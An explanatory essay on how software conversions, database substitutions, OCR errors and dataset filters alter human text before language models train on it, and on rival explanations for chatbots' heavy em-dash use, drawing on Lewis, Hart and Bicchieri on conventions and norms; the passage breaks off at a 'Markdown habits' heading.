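# When language models mistake artefacts of text production for human norms

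## What does it mean to mistake an artefact for a human norm?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of mostly human writing. Developers rely on that collection as a record of how people write, argue and advise one another, but the record is imperfect. Word processors change punctuation, publishers edit, the companies that gather the data keep some pages and discard others, and paid raters steer the finished system towards answers they like. These processes leave *artefacts of data production*, which are regularities that come from how human output was made, altered, selected or stored rather than from the author's choice. A model can learn an artefact as readily as it learns grammar, and may then reproduce the artefact or treat it as the proper way to write.

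The standard example is the em dash, the long dash about as wide as a capital M. A blogger who writes as kvibber moved to the publishing program WordPress in 2003 and found that it changed plain keyboard punctuation into typographers' characters, turning two typed hyphens into an em dash. Mann's *ai slop and the em dash* shows that the editing window still holds the hyphens while the rendered page has the dash. A program that collects web pages gets the rendered page. Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages that developers use as training data, has held kvibber's older site for years. A model trained on that page therefore gets the em dash, with no record of the hyphens. kvibber concludes that models write em dashes because real people's pages contain them. This argument is based on how the software works and has no measurements to support it, and people dispute whether it explains the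 dashes in chatbots' answers.

### From keystrokes to tokens

Before training, a program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. A double hyphen and an em dash have different numbers, and the numbers don't indicate that the two are related.

Training then consists of prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the list as a candidate for the next place. The training program looks up which token actually follows in the text and adjusts the model so that this token would have had a higher probability. Written out, training drives down the quantity

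$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the model's probability for it. The sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the record. To take invented numbers: suppose the data contain 1,000 places where the preceding words are alike, and 60 of them continue with an em dash and none with two hyphens. The best the model can do is to give the em dash 6% and the hyphens nothing. If the writers typed hyphens in 50 of those 60 places, the sum comes out exactly the same.

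This first and largest stage is *pretraining*. It yields a system that continues documents, so given half a blog post, it writes the other half. *Post-training* turns that system into an assistant by training it further on sample answers, on people's ratings of rival answers, or on rewards for completing tasks. An artefact can therefore enter during pretraining, from the collected text, or during post-training, from the raters' tastes and working conditions. Post-training also matters because an assistant that edits people's drafts has many more occasions to correct their punctuation than a system that only continues documents.

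### Choices at one remove

Whether something is an artefact depends on its cause, and causes are less clear-cut than the story of the hyphens suggests. Willison (2026), a programmer whom readers occasionally accuse of letting a model write his blog, traced his em dashes to a line of code in the blog's software that converts any hyphen with a space on either side. The code dates back to at least 2015. Willison chose to use em dashes, but he made that choice once and the software has applied it ever since. 99% Invisible's podcast episode *The Em Dash* describes Bryan Vance, who simply chose to use the mark. A Reddit user accused him of using AI because, the user claimed, a normal keyboard cannot produce such long dashes.

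The WordPress blogger kvibber falls somewhere in between. The conversion annoyed kvibber at first, but within about a year kvibber had come to think that it made text more legible, and has been happy with it since. In the earliest posts the em dash is plainly an artefact. In the later ones kvibber knew about the conversion and approved of it, but did not choose any individual dash. It seems best to call these later dashes borderline. A reader of the published pages could not tell them from Vance's or Willison's, and neither can a model trained on those pages.

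### Character, job and frequency

A model could learn three things about a dash. The first is the character itself, an em dash rather than a shorter en dash or two hyphens. The second is what the mark does in a sentence, such as setting off an aside. The third is how often writers interrupt their sentences this way.

Punctuation marks and their purposes don't match one to one in ordinary human writing. American writers use the em dash, normally without spaces, for the same purposes as British writers use the en dash, according to Shady Characters (2025), a blog about punctuation. 99% Invisible points out that the em dash can also replace commas, colons, semicolons and parentheses.

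Software may alter any one of the three without changing the others. When WordPress turns two hyphens into an em dash, it changes only the character. The sentence still breaks where the writer intended, so em dashes become more common in the record but interrupted sentences do not. A model that trains on the page learns the writer's sentence structure correctly but is wrong about which characters the writer typed.

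Other conversions stop the text from working as intended. kvibber complains of note-taking apps that convert punctuation inside snippets of program code, where the plain character has a function that the typographic one lacks. Willison's line of code, as published, would also turn the minus sign in a subtraction into an em dash if it had spaces around it. Selecting which texts to keep can also change how often a character appears, even if every character stays as the writer typed it. A company that kept magazine articles and threw out chat logs would probably end up with more dashes per page.

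Shady Characters reports that the popular complaint about chatbots is how often they use em dashes. Character substitution is directly relevant to why a model writes an em dash where a typist would have typed two hyphens, but much less relevant to why the model interrupts so many sentences.

### Regularities, conventions and norms

A *regularity* is any recurring pattern, whatever its cause. Some regularities are not conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the examples of eating, sleeping and breathing, which everyone does.

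The philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential account of what a convention is in his book *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems, in which several arrangements would suit everybody and the main thing is that people settle on the same one. Driving on the right is the usual example. In the first version of his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in full, a regularity in a population is a convention if these five things hold and are common knowledge there:

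1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer general conformity to some incompatible alternative, on the same proviso.

Lewis then relaxed this to allow for exceptions. The fifth condition captures the arbitrariness of conventions. In short, a *convention* is a pattern that people follow because they expect others to follow it, though another pattern would have worked as well. A publisher's choice between the American and the British dash seems a fair but imperfect example. Wayne Davis objects to Lewis that fashions solve no coordination problem, since people do not usually care how others dress. Much the same might be true of dashes that every reader understands.

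A *norm* is a pattern that people follow because they believe they ought to, and they would criticise anyone who broke it. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished such rules from habits, which are also regular behaviour. His example of a habit is a group's going to the cinema on Saturday nights. Members need not know that the rest of the group shares the habit, and nobody need criticise someone who stays at home. His example of a rule is that men bare their heads in church. Others criticise a man who keeps his hat on, and most of the group, often including the man himself, regard the criticism as justified. At least some members also see the practice as a standard for the whole group, which Hart called the internal aspect of a rule.

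Hart's rules include minor ones, such as those of correct speech. In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he gives the example that it is wrong to say "you was". People teach such rules and appeal to them when correcting one another, though it would be too strong to call following them a "duty". The rules of punctuation presumably belong in the same class.

Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), distinguishes habits from norms by asking what a person's preference depends on. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would do so even if everyone else stopped, so this is only a shared habit. A woman who starts wearing miniskirts because she believes enough others do is following a *descriptive norm*. Conventions are stable descriptive norms. With a *social norm*, a person prefers to conform on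 condition that she believes both that enough others conform and that enough others expect her to, possibly under threat of sanctions. Bicchieri confines social norms to situations in which private interest conflicts with joint gain. That would exclude most punctuation, so Hart's wider notion is more useful here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* also uses "norms" broadly, for a group's rules about what its members may, must and must not do.

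Counting how often people do something establishes very little of this. Only the first of Lewis's five conditions concerns what people do, and the rest concern what they expect and prefer. Bicchieri's conditions for the existence of a social norm do not require conformity, so a population can have a norm that it is not currently following. For example, an article from McGill University gives a frequency of 1,621.88 em dashes per million in OpenWebText, a text collection that resembles models' training data. The article has no matching figure for its comparison collection, but one would not help here. The frequency could result from a software default, a widespread taste, a house style that editors find convenient, or a rule that they enforce.

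People get this kind of inference wrong too. Bicchieri describes a norm against premarital sex. People can't directly observe whether others follow it, so they judge by visible consequences such as teenage pregnancies. If couples break the norm but take precautions, pregnancies stay rare, and observers continue to mistake this for evidence that most people follow the norm.

A fair objection to this is that training text shows a model more than how often patterns occur. It includes style guides, teachers' corrections and quarrels about commas, which contain plenty of Hart's "ought" and "wrong". So although frequency establishes neither a convention nor a norm, a model may well learn from this other evidence which patterns people insist on.

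But even a good prediction of criticism does not capture what Hart meant by a rule. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give his example of an observer who ignores what drivers think and learns to see a red light as a sign that people will stop. This observer could predict the traffic quite well but would miss that the light gives drivers a *reason* to stop, and gives everyone else a reason to blame those who do not.

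### Signs that a model treats a pattern as a norm

A model that writes em dashes at the rate in its training data is only reproducing an artefact. Treating the artefact as a norm would involve some further behaviour. In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro lists how people show that they accept a rule, on Hart's account. They conform, criticise those who do not, do not object when others criticise, and use words such as "ought" and "wrong". This list suggests three observable signs that a model is treating an artefact as a norm.

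- *The model produces the pattern where the software that caused it is absent.* Comments in program code are a good place to look, because programmers usually type them into editors that leave hyphens alone. A model that wrote em dashes in blog posts and hyphens in code comments would be following the record closely. A model that wrote em dashes in both would have carried the pattern beyond its cause. This is weak evidence by itself, since a mere habit can spread in the same way.
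- *The model corrects people who depart from the pattern.* Someone can give it a paragraph with double hyphens to proofread and see what happens. A silent substitution counts for something, and a remark that the hyphens are an error counts for more. This sign comes closest to Hart's difference between the cinema and the church.
- *The model goes on doing so after someone tells it the cause.* Bicchieri proposes a similar exercise for people: ask a habitual truth-teller whether he would still tell the truth in a world where he found that people systematically lie, and the answer may show what his honesty depended on. In the same way, one can tell the model that the blogger typed two hyphens and that WordPress did the rest. If it then stops calling the hyphens an error, its corrections depended on a claim about human practice and changed with the evidence. If it still insists that the blogger's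 dashes show how careful writers punctuate, they did not.

The last of these needs some care, because some reasons for preferring the em dash still hold after the model is told where the dashes came from. kvibber came to like the converted punctuation for its legibility, and a model that cites legibility is not mistaken about the dashes' origin. Continuing to correct others is also different from continuing to use em dashes. The website Technically, which explains software terms, claims that chatbots are hard to stop from using em dashes even with explicit instructions. That would show a stubborn habit, since an order to stop doesn't tell the model what caused the dashes, and a person who cannot shake off a verbal tic is not expecting everyone else to share it.

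These signs apply Hart's account of people to software, and they are not a validated test. "Mistake" therefore describes only a model's behaviour here, and implies nothing about whether the model has beliefs or experiences. Hart's account partly suits this use, because he held that feelings of compulsion are neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule and looked to criticism and demands instead. But he also required a reflective critical attitude behind the criticism, which a model might lack even if it showed all three signs.

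## How is human writing altered before a model sees it?

The blogger's hyphens became em dashes because a programmer had written a rule into WordPress, and anyone can look the rule up. Other programs have rules of their own, which often disagree. To see how much depends on the program, take a sentence typed on an ordinary keyboard:

`He said "maybe"--then nothing...`

The sentence has a pair of straight quotation marks, two hyphens and three full stops. All belong to ASCII, the set of 128 characters that practically every computer can handle. Any of them may be gone by the time a model trains on the sentence.

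### What writing software does to the sentence

Microsoft Word makes the first changes, while the writer is still typing. Under the rules in Microsoft's *AutoFormat as you Type*, straight quotation marks become curly ones, two hyphens with no spaces around them become an em dash, and a single hyphen with a space on each side becomes the shorter en dash. The example has no spaces around its two hyphens, so it becomes `He said “maybe”—then nothing...`. A separate feature, AutoCorrect, can turn the three full stops into a single ellipsis character. Curly quotation marks are Word's default, according to *I Don't Want Curly Quotes / I Want Curly Quotes*, a help page for Word users. The dash rule is probably on by default too, since a writer quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple’s Bad Beta Decision on Em and En Dashes in iOS 11* (2017) describes Word as making that substitution silently. A writer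 who notices the change can press Ctrl+Z to restore the hyphens.

iPhones do much the same. Apple's *Keynote User Guide for iPhone* describes a setting called Smart Punctuation, which turns double hyphens into dashes and straight quotation marks into curly ones, in Keynote and in other apps. The setting arrived with iOS 11 and is on by default, according to Nutrient's *Smart Punctuation in iOS*, a software company's guide for developers. The writer whom Daring Fireball, a technology blog, quoted had objected when a test version of iOS 11 made two hyphens an en dash and kept the em dash for three. A billion people, the writer reckoned, while allowing that this might be an exaggeration, had learned that two hyphens give a long dash. Word and similar programs had taught them that.

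Blogging software usually converts plain punctuation to typographic characters when the writer publishes. An early example is John Gruber's plug-in for the blogging program Movable Type, documented in Daring Fireball's *SmartyPants* (2004). It leaves the plain characters in the saved post and changes only the published page. The first version converted two hyphens to a dash only if they had spaces around them. Gruber dropped that condition within three months because many people don't put spaces around their dashes.

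WordPress converts typed hyphens into dashes with a function called `wptexturize`. It runs on every post unless someone adds a line of code to switch it off, and users of WordPress.com, the hosted service, can't switch it off, according to the programming blog wiert.me (2025). The source code, given in WordPress' *wptexturize*, always turns three hyphens into an em dash. It turns two hyphens into an em dash if they have spaces around them and an en dash if they don't.

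Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, follows a third set of rules. According to Pandoc's *Typography*, the program turns two hyphens into an en dash and three into an em dash, whatever the spacing. It does this by default for Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and lists that many programmers use.

| Program | `"maybe"--then` becomes | `...` becomes | On by default? |
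|---|---|---|---|
| Word, AutoFormat | `“maybe”—then` | no rule | quotation marks yes, dashes probably |
| iPhone, Smart Punctuation | `“maybe”—then` | no rule listed | yes |
| SmartyPants | `“maybe”—then` | `…` | only once installed |
| WordPress | `“maybe”–then` | `…` | yes |
| Pandoc, reading Markdown | `“maybe”–then` | `…` | yes |

Word turns two hyphens into an em dash when they have no spaces around them, whereas WordPress does so only when they have spaces. This qualifies the standard example, because under WordPress's current rules a blogger who types two hyphens without spaces gets an en dash, which hardly anyone associates with chatbots. A table on rene.seindal.dk agrees with the documented rules. Its compiler found WordPress's code so unhelpful on the point that he typed out every combination and recorded the results. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) mistakenly describes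 Pandoc as turning two hyphens into an em dash, which Pandoc's manual contradicts.

On a WordPress site, the example goes through three forms before it joins a training set:

```
Stored in the blog:     He said "maybe"--then nothing...
Sent to the browser:    He said &#8220;maybe&#8221;&#8211;then nothing&#8230;
Extracted as text:      He said “maybe”–then nothing…
```

The middle line contains numeric codes that web pages can use in place of unusual characters. An extraction program normally decodes them, so the model gets the last line, which has all of the author's words but none of the original punctuation.

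Conversions also make the same mistakes each time. SmartyPants treats the apostrophe in `'Twas` as an opening quotation mark and curls it backwards. Gruber doubted that anyone could solve this in general, and he found the same mistake in every word processor he tried. WordPress handles `'twas` correctly because its programmers gave it a short list of such words. But it turns the hyphen in `5 - 5` into an en dash, as the tests at rene.seindal.dk confirm, although a typographer would want a minus sign. In one respect, a backwards apostrophe is a better example of an artefact than an em dash, because hardly anyone would defend it.

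WordPress and SmartyPants both leave text unchanged if the author has marked it as code. SmartyPants can also run in reverse, and Daring Fireball suggests doing this for news feeds, where curly characters may cause trouble. A blogger who followed that advice would publish the same post with dashes on the page and hyphens in the feed. A model would learn from whichever version the crawler collected.

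### Journals and databases

Software may also remove typographic characters from a text after it leaves its author. The best measurements of this come from biomedical research, where databases supply paper abstracts in bulk to anyone building a text collection.

Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, tested four of the interfaces through which programs download these abstracts. He took a random sample of 4,000 English-language research articles published in 2024 from PubMed Central, an archive of full papers. He then compared the archive's version of each abstract with the versions from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. He had registered the list of characters and the extraction code beforehand. He used a lenient standard, counting an abstract as preserving a class of characters if even one character of that class survived.

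PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's search database, had replaced curly quotation marks with straight ones and every sort of dash with a plain hyphen in almost all the abstracts. Of 2,113 abstracts that had typographic punctuation in the archive, 12 (0.6%) had any left in PubMed, compared with 34.0% in OpenAlex, 96.1% in Semantic Scholar and 98.0% in Crossref.

PubMed kept Greek letters in 99.3% of the abstracts that had them and mathematical symbols in 99.7%, so the cause isn't an old system that can't store unusual characters. The people who run the database may have had a good reason for replacing punctuation, and a search engine that treats all dashes alike is easier to use. But Czuma notes that the Library doesn't mention the replacement in its published description of its character set, so someone who downloads the abstracts has no warning that the punctuation isn't the journal's.

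In *em—ergence of the em—dash*, a separate study of preprints, Czuma (2026) describes running into the problem when he first searched PubMed for em dashes in medical writing and found none. Medical authors do use them occasionally. On medRxiv, a server for medical papers not yet peer reviewed, 4.23% of discussion sections contained at least one even before ChatGPT came out. A model trained on PubMed alone would wrongly learn that medical authors never use em dashes.

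Only 104 of the 4,000 abstracts in the audit originally had an em dash. About 28 of those kept it in OpenAlex and one in PubMed, so PubMed makes an already rare mark almost non-existent. The en dash is the larger loss, since 27% of the abstracts used it, mostly in ranges such as "300–500 mg", and PubMed kept it in 0.6% of those. Language models also train on many other sources, and a model that saw medical papers from several of them would more likely learn that em dashes are missing from one kind of record. Czuma acknowledges not testing any effect on models.

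His reference texts are also not an exact record of what the authors typed. Publishers may change punctuation when they typeset a paper, and he treats the archive's version as the most that any interface could return. He is less careful with the preprints, and describes the em dashes he counted on medRxiv as the marks the authors entered. But medRxiv produces its text files by automatic conversion from PDFs, and many authors presumably wrote in Word. If so, some of them typed two hyphens that Word converted. He checks two formulaic parts of each paper. The share with an em dash rose only from 0.22% to 0.46% in the acknowledgements and stayed close to zero in the data availability statements. This is evidence against a large change in the conversion over time, but the check would not detect a conversion that altered dashes at a steady rate.

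Word turns the two hyphens in the example sentence into an em dash, and the journal prints the dash. If PubMed then replaces the dash with a single hyphen, as Czuma's description suggests, it returns `"maybe"-then`. The quotation marks are back to what the author typed, but there is now one hyphen instead of two, which makes the result look like a compound word.

Other losses come from how a database stores its text. OpenAlex keeps an abstract as an index, which lists each word with the positions where it occurs. To rebuild the abstract, a user sorts the words by position and joins them with ordinary spaces. The index doesn't record spaces, so the special ones that typesetters use, such as the thin space between a number and its unit, are always lost. *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues* (2026) describes larger losses. Some abstracts stop at exactly 200 characters, which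 suggests a limit in the software that imports them, and some PubMed entries hold only the conclusion of a longer abstract. A model trained on enough of these incomplete abstracts might learn that medical abstracts are short and rarely mention methods.

Crossref, where publishers deposit records of what they publish, had the best punctuation but lacked a quarter of the abstracts, including all 360 from Elsevier and all 105 from the American Chemical Society. A collection built from it would therefore reproduce the punctuation of medical papers faithfully but leave out some of the largest publishers. Semantic Scholar is probably the better choice for studying dashes, because it did well on both punctuation and coverage.

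Encoding errors sometimes corrupt characters. Ecer (2026), in *Incorrectly encoded characters in FTP preprint_fulltext for SciELO Preprints*, reported that all 424 preprint files he had downloaded from the archive Europe PMC contained wrongly encoded characters. In one of them, the symbol for an unreadable character stands between "BioISI" and "Biosystems" in the name of a Portuguese institute, where a dash would fit. This is one user's report, but a person who reads the file can tell at once that no author wrote that symbol.

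### Words that nobody wrote

Optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a printed page into text, can produce phrases that the author never wrote, whereas the software described so far only changes marks and spaces or cuts text short. The program has to identify the letters and work out their reading order. On a page with two columns, it may get every letter right but still read straight across the gap between the columns.

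This seems to have happened with "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The news site Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist spotted the phrase in a published paper in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

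Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" into language models. They found the same column error in scans of two papers from the 1950s. They also found the phrase in the English captions or abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, apparently through mistranslation. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

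Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently continued with the phrase. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are newer but no longer current, still did. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all used the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative. After comparing what developers had disclosed about each model's training data, the researchers named Common Crawl as the most likely source.

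There is good evidence that the models learned the phrase, but it is less certain where they learned it. GPT-3 is over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorize rare phrases better, so training data may not be the only reason for the difference between them. The test also doesn't show whether the bad scans or the mistranslated papers contributed more to the error. A model that completes a passage with the words it saw there may only have memorized the passage, so the test doesn't show that the model would recommend the technique to a chemist.

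People found ways to make sense of the phrase. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about a 2024 paper that used it, the publisher replied that the journal's editor had accepted it as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the paper was about bacterial cellulose, which, as Magazinov pointed out, is not a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

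### From web page to training set

A crawler such as Common Crawl's downloads whole web pages, including their menus, cookie notices, advertisements and comment forms. Model developers then run several programs over these pages, each with its own rules for what counts as text.

First, an extractor is meant to keep the main body of the web page and discard the rest. It also keeps, alters or drops tables, formulas and code, whose layout carries part of their meaning. Discarding every comment section removes a good deal of informal writing. If the extractor leaves menus in, a model trained on the text learns that documents begin with "Home" and "About us".

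Developers then filter the text. The best-known set of filters belongs to C4, a collection that Google researchers made from Common Crawl in 2019 and that many later models trained on. C4 keeps a line only if it ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. It drops very short lines and pages, pages with any word from a list of obscenities, and pages with a curly bracket, which is common in program code but rare in prose. Each rule is a reasonable way to remove junk, but the punctuation rule also removes poems, headings, shopping lists and most chat messages. The filtered text therefore makes it look as if people end nearly every line with proper punctuation.

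These filters can also interact with the earlier conversions. Suppose a developer writes a simple version of the line rule, which keeps a line only if its last character is a full stop, a question mark, an exclamation mark or a straight quotation mark. The example as typed ends in a full stop and passes. The WordPress version ends in `…`, which is a different character, so the filter removes the whole line. It would also remove any line of dialogue that ends in a curly quotation mark. A careful programmer would keep these lines, but only by thinking to add the converted characters to the rule.

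Deduplication removes repeated text, so that a news agency's story on 500 websites doesn't count 500 times. The strictest method computes a *hash* of each passage, a short code that depends on its exact characters, and discards passages whose codes match. Czuma points out that this method misses a copy if even one character differs. The same abstract from PubMed and from Crossref yields two different hashes, and both copies stay in. Methods that look for approximate matches are less affected by such differences.

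As a last step, many developers use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good writing, and discard the pages with low scores. If the examples come from edited magazines, the classifier favours the magazines' house style as well as clear prose. Freeburg argues that selecting for quality also favours websites where people write in Markdown, such as the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow, and therefore favours Markdown habits. This is plausible, but he concedes that there are no precise public figures for the share of Markdown in training data.

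### Additions, deletions and changed proportions

Word processors, blogging software and misread columns add patterns to the written record. When word processors and blogging software replace two hyphens with an em dash, they also remove an example of someone typing hyphens. PubMed's substitutions mostly delete patterns, although they also put plain hyphens where the journal had none. OpenAlex's index deletes special spaces. Deduplication, quality classifiers and the gaps in Crossref don't alter the surviving texts, but they change how often each kind of text appears. C4's filters both cut lines from pages and reject whole pages. A strict enough filter effectively deletes a kind of text, and training on C4 alone would give a model little evidence that people write computer programs.

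Changed proportions are the hardest alteration to notice. Anyone with the original text can compare it with the altered copy and see that a dash used to be two hyphens, which is essentially how Czuma's audit works. But a page that a quality classifier kept would match its original, so seeing the classifier's effect would also require the pages it discarded.

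## Does software explain why chatbots use so many em dashes?

Conversion software probably helps explain which character chatbots write, but not why some of them break up their sentences so often. The best-supported explanation for that is post-training, in which companies trained their assistants to give answers that users liked. But the evidence is thin, and there are several rival explanations.

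### Human and machine rates

Chatbots' use of em dashes is puzzling only in comparison with people's, and counts of how often people use the mark vary a good deal. Jack Brewster (2026) analysed essays from 143 publications on the newsletter platform Substack and found about one em dash per 1,000 words in top essays from before ChatGPT. The McGill University article's figure for OpenWebText works out at about 1.6 per 1,000. Freeburg found a mean of 3.23 per 1,000 in eight published essays of criticism, journalism and technical writing totalling 57,232 words, with individual essays ranging from 0.33 to 17.12.

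In February and March 2026, Freeburg, an independent researcher, also measured how often the models used em dashes. Twelve models from five companies wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics each, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given three. Including a second round under a restriction described below, the essays totalled about 240,000 words. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and GPT-5.4 used 1.43. Meta's two Llama models used none.

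Some chatbots use em dashes about three times as often as the human essayists did, and others hardly use them. Any explanation has to cover both. Even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range, since a few writers use that many dashes, and Freeburg accepts that "overuse" depends on genre and author. But GPT-4.1 writes this way by default, on everyday topics, for every user.

### The case for automatic conversion

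Tony Stubblebine, the chief executive of the blogging platform Medium, makes the boldest version of the software claim. *Medium CEO explains how AI is changing writing* (Johnson, 2025) quotes him as saying on a podcast that Medium's text is very heavy on em dashes and that chatbots write them "because the AI is trained on Medium". Medium turns two hyphens into an em dash because its founder was fond of typography, according to Technically's *AI and the — em dash* (2026). Stubblebine also thinks Medium is big enough to "poison" the results of any language model. Johnson doubts the claim about dashes and asks whether Medium also wants credit for "delve" and flowery descriptions. Manton Reece, who heard Stubblebine repeat the claim on another podcast, called it wild and had trouble accepting it.

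kvibber's argument about WordPress, which may run 42% of all websites by a figure that kvibber mentions without vouching for it, is more modest. It is a reply to readers who treat the mark as proof of machine authorship. As a reply it works, because it only needs em dashes to be present in human pages. It gives no reason for a model to use more of them than those pages contain.

### Goedecke's objection

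The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, rejects all typographical explanations because they don't explain why models use the punctuation mark, which works like a pair of parentheses or a punchier comma, more than people do. He writes that he might accept one if people commonly typed hyphens as a stand-in and the question were why models print em dashes instead. He makes the same point about scanning errors. If a scanner misread the hyphen in "double-crossed" as an em dash, a model would learn to put em dashes inside compound words, not around asides.

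Suppose, for illustration, that writers interrupt their sentences with a dash three times per 1,000 words, typing one as an em dash and two as double hyphens. Software conversion raises the em dashes in the record from one to three and removes the double hyphens. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the record, so the model will write three em dashes per 1,000 words, three times as many as the writers typed, but will interrupt its sentences no more often than they did. For conversion to explain GPT-4.1's 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, the writers would have to make more than ten such interruptions per 1,000 words.

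A threefold rise in the character could still matter to readers. The Reddit user who accused Bryan Vance complained about the length of his dashes, and a chatbot that wrote two hyphens would presumably have attracted less attention. Conversion may therefore partly explain why people noticed the dashes.

There is also a technical exception that Goedecke doesn't discuss. When a chatbot writes, a program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It may first raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale them so that they add up to one. A *temperature* $T$ below 1 makes the likeliest tokens even likelier. Suppose that at some point in a sentence 30% of writers use a comma, 20% a parenthesis, 20% a semicolon and 30% a dash, and that half of the dash users type two hyphens. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that learned from the typed text would produce a dash of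 either kind 21% of the time. If it learned from the converted text, it would do so 35% of the time. In this example, combining the two spellings into one token makes the model use dashes more often than the writers did.

This only works where a dash is already one of the most popular choices. Where 80% of writers use a comma and 20% a dash, the same setting cuts even converted dashes to about 6%. Dashes are a minority choice in most places, so sharpening would probably reduce them overall. Freeburg also left the temperature at each company's default rather than lowering it for the experiment.

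Developers may give extra weight to sites they consider well written, and Technically suggests they did this with Medium. Extra weight would raise a model's dash rate if Medium's authors use more dashes than other people. But the cause would then be the authors' taste and the developers' preference for those authors, and the increase would be just as large if every author had typed the em dash by hand. The Medium theory needs a count of how often Medium's writers interrupt their own sentences, and Stubblebine's remarks don't include one.

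Timing is another difficulty. WordPress has converted punctuation since 2003, but Goedecke told 99% Invisible that GPT-3.5, from November 2022, used few em dashes. He estimates that GPT-4o used about ten times as many. Punctuation conversion can't explain that increase unless OpenAI began to favour converted pages much more strongly between the two models.

Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, asked seventeen models for blog, Reddit and LinkedIn posts and found no doubled or tripled hyphens in the answers. Software that converts typed hyphens into dashes could help explain this, since it removes those hyphens from the training text. It seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because plenty of typed hyphens survive in code comments and unconverted posts, and a model that simply copied its training text would write a few of them.

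The spacing around the dashes fits the WordPress explanation less well. WordPress currently turns two hyphens into an em dash only if they have spaces around them, so a model that got its dashes mainly from WordPress should usually include the spaces too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so all 62 times in Keleher's sample, but GPT-4.1 left them out 52 of 58 times and Mistral Large all 99 times. Unspaced dashes are the style of the *Chicago Manual of Style* and much American publishing. They could still have come from Word or Medium, and post-training could have changed the spacing, so this evidence counts only against WordPress as the main source.

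### Older books

Goedecke himself thinks chatbots use so many dashes because AI companies scanned a lot of old books. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning print books in February 2024, and he thinks it reasonable to assume that OpenAI did something similar between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The pirated collections the companies had used earlier probably favour recent and popular titles, so the newly scanned books would be older on average, and older books have more dashes.

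This theory answers his own objection, since nineteenth-century authors did interrupt themselves that often, but the difference is too small to explain how many dashes chatbots use. In the punctuation study he relies on, dashes peaked at about 3.5 per 1,000 words in 1860, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades, which he rounds to about 30% more in 1860. Even a model trained only on average prose from 1860 would end up at 3.5, and GPT-4.1 writes three times as many.

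Some old books do reach the chatbots' rates. *Jane Eyre* has a dash every 90 words, or about 11 per 1,000, and *Moby-Dick* has about 8, according to 99% Invisible. But OpenAI would have had to weight the most dash-filled novels very heavily, and one would expect other traces of them. Goedecke also wonders why AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*. He doesn't know when OpenAI started scanning, and he admits that out-of-copyright classics may have made the earlier collections older than he supposes. He calls the theory largely speculation but still thinks it is the most likely one.

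### Saving tokens and keeping options open

The data analyst's question about which texts went into the training data may matter less if something about prediction itself favours the dash. Maria Sukhareva combines the two ideas. *A fine line* (Lumley, 2025) reports her argument that older books brought more em dashes into the training data and that an em dash takes fewer tokens than other ways of setting off a remark. Her evidence includes token counts showing that a sentence often takes more tokens when someone removes its dash.

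Goedecke doubts that em dashes save much, because an equally short comma would work in many of the sentences where chatbots use them. In one experiment, models paraphrased sentences that had em dashes, and the results were longer. Goedecke points out that the experiment had no control to show whether paraphrasing also lengthens sentences without dashes. He adds that a model such as GPT-4o could waffle less if it were under pressure to be brief.

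The pretraining objective is also a reason to doubt that models use em dashes to save tokens. It rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text and gives no extra reward for shorter sentences. Saving tokens could only matter in post-training, if a company penalised long answers.

In *The Optionality Trap*, Lamba notes that a model has to choose a punctuation mark before it has produced the words that follow. A colon commits it to an explanation and a semicolon to a parallel thought, but almost anything can follow an em dash, including a fragment, a correction or a new clause. Lamba argues that the model therefore picks the dash wherever the continuation is open, because it is rarely wrong there. If so, chatbots should exceed the human rate most where the next words are hardest to predict, though Lamba has not yet tested this. Lamba adds that one dash may make the next more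 likely, since the model's own output becomes part of the text it is continuing.

But human writers face open continuations too, and the record already shows what they did. If writers put a dash at such a point one time in ten, the best prediction is a one-in-ten chance of a dash, however convenient the mark is. Goedecke objects that other punctuation is about as flexible. Both theories also apply to every model that produces text token by token. GPT-3.5 worked that way and used few em dashes. The Llama models also work that way, and they used none in Freeburg's essays.

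### Markdown habits

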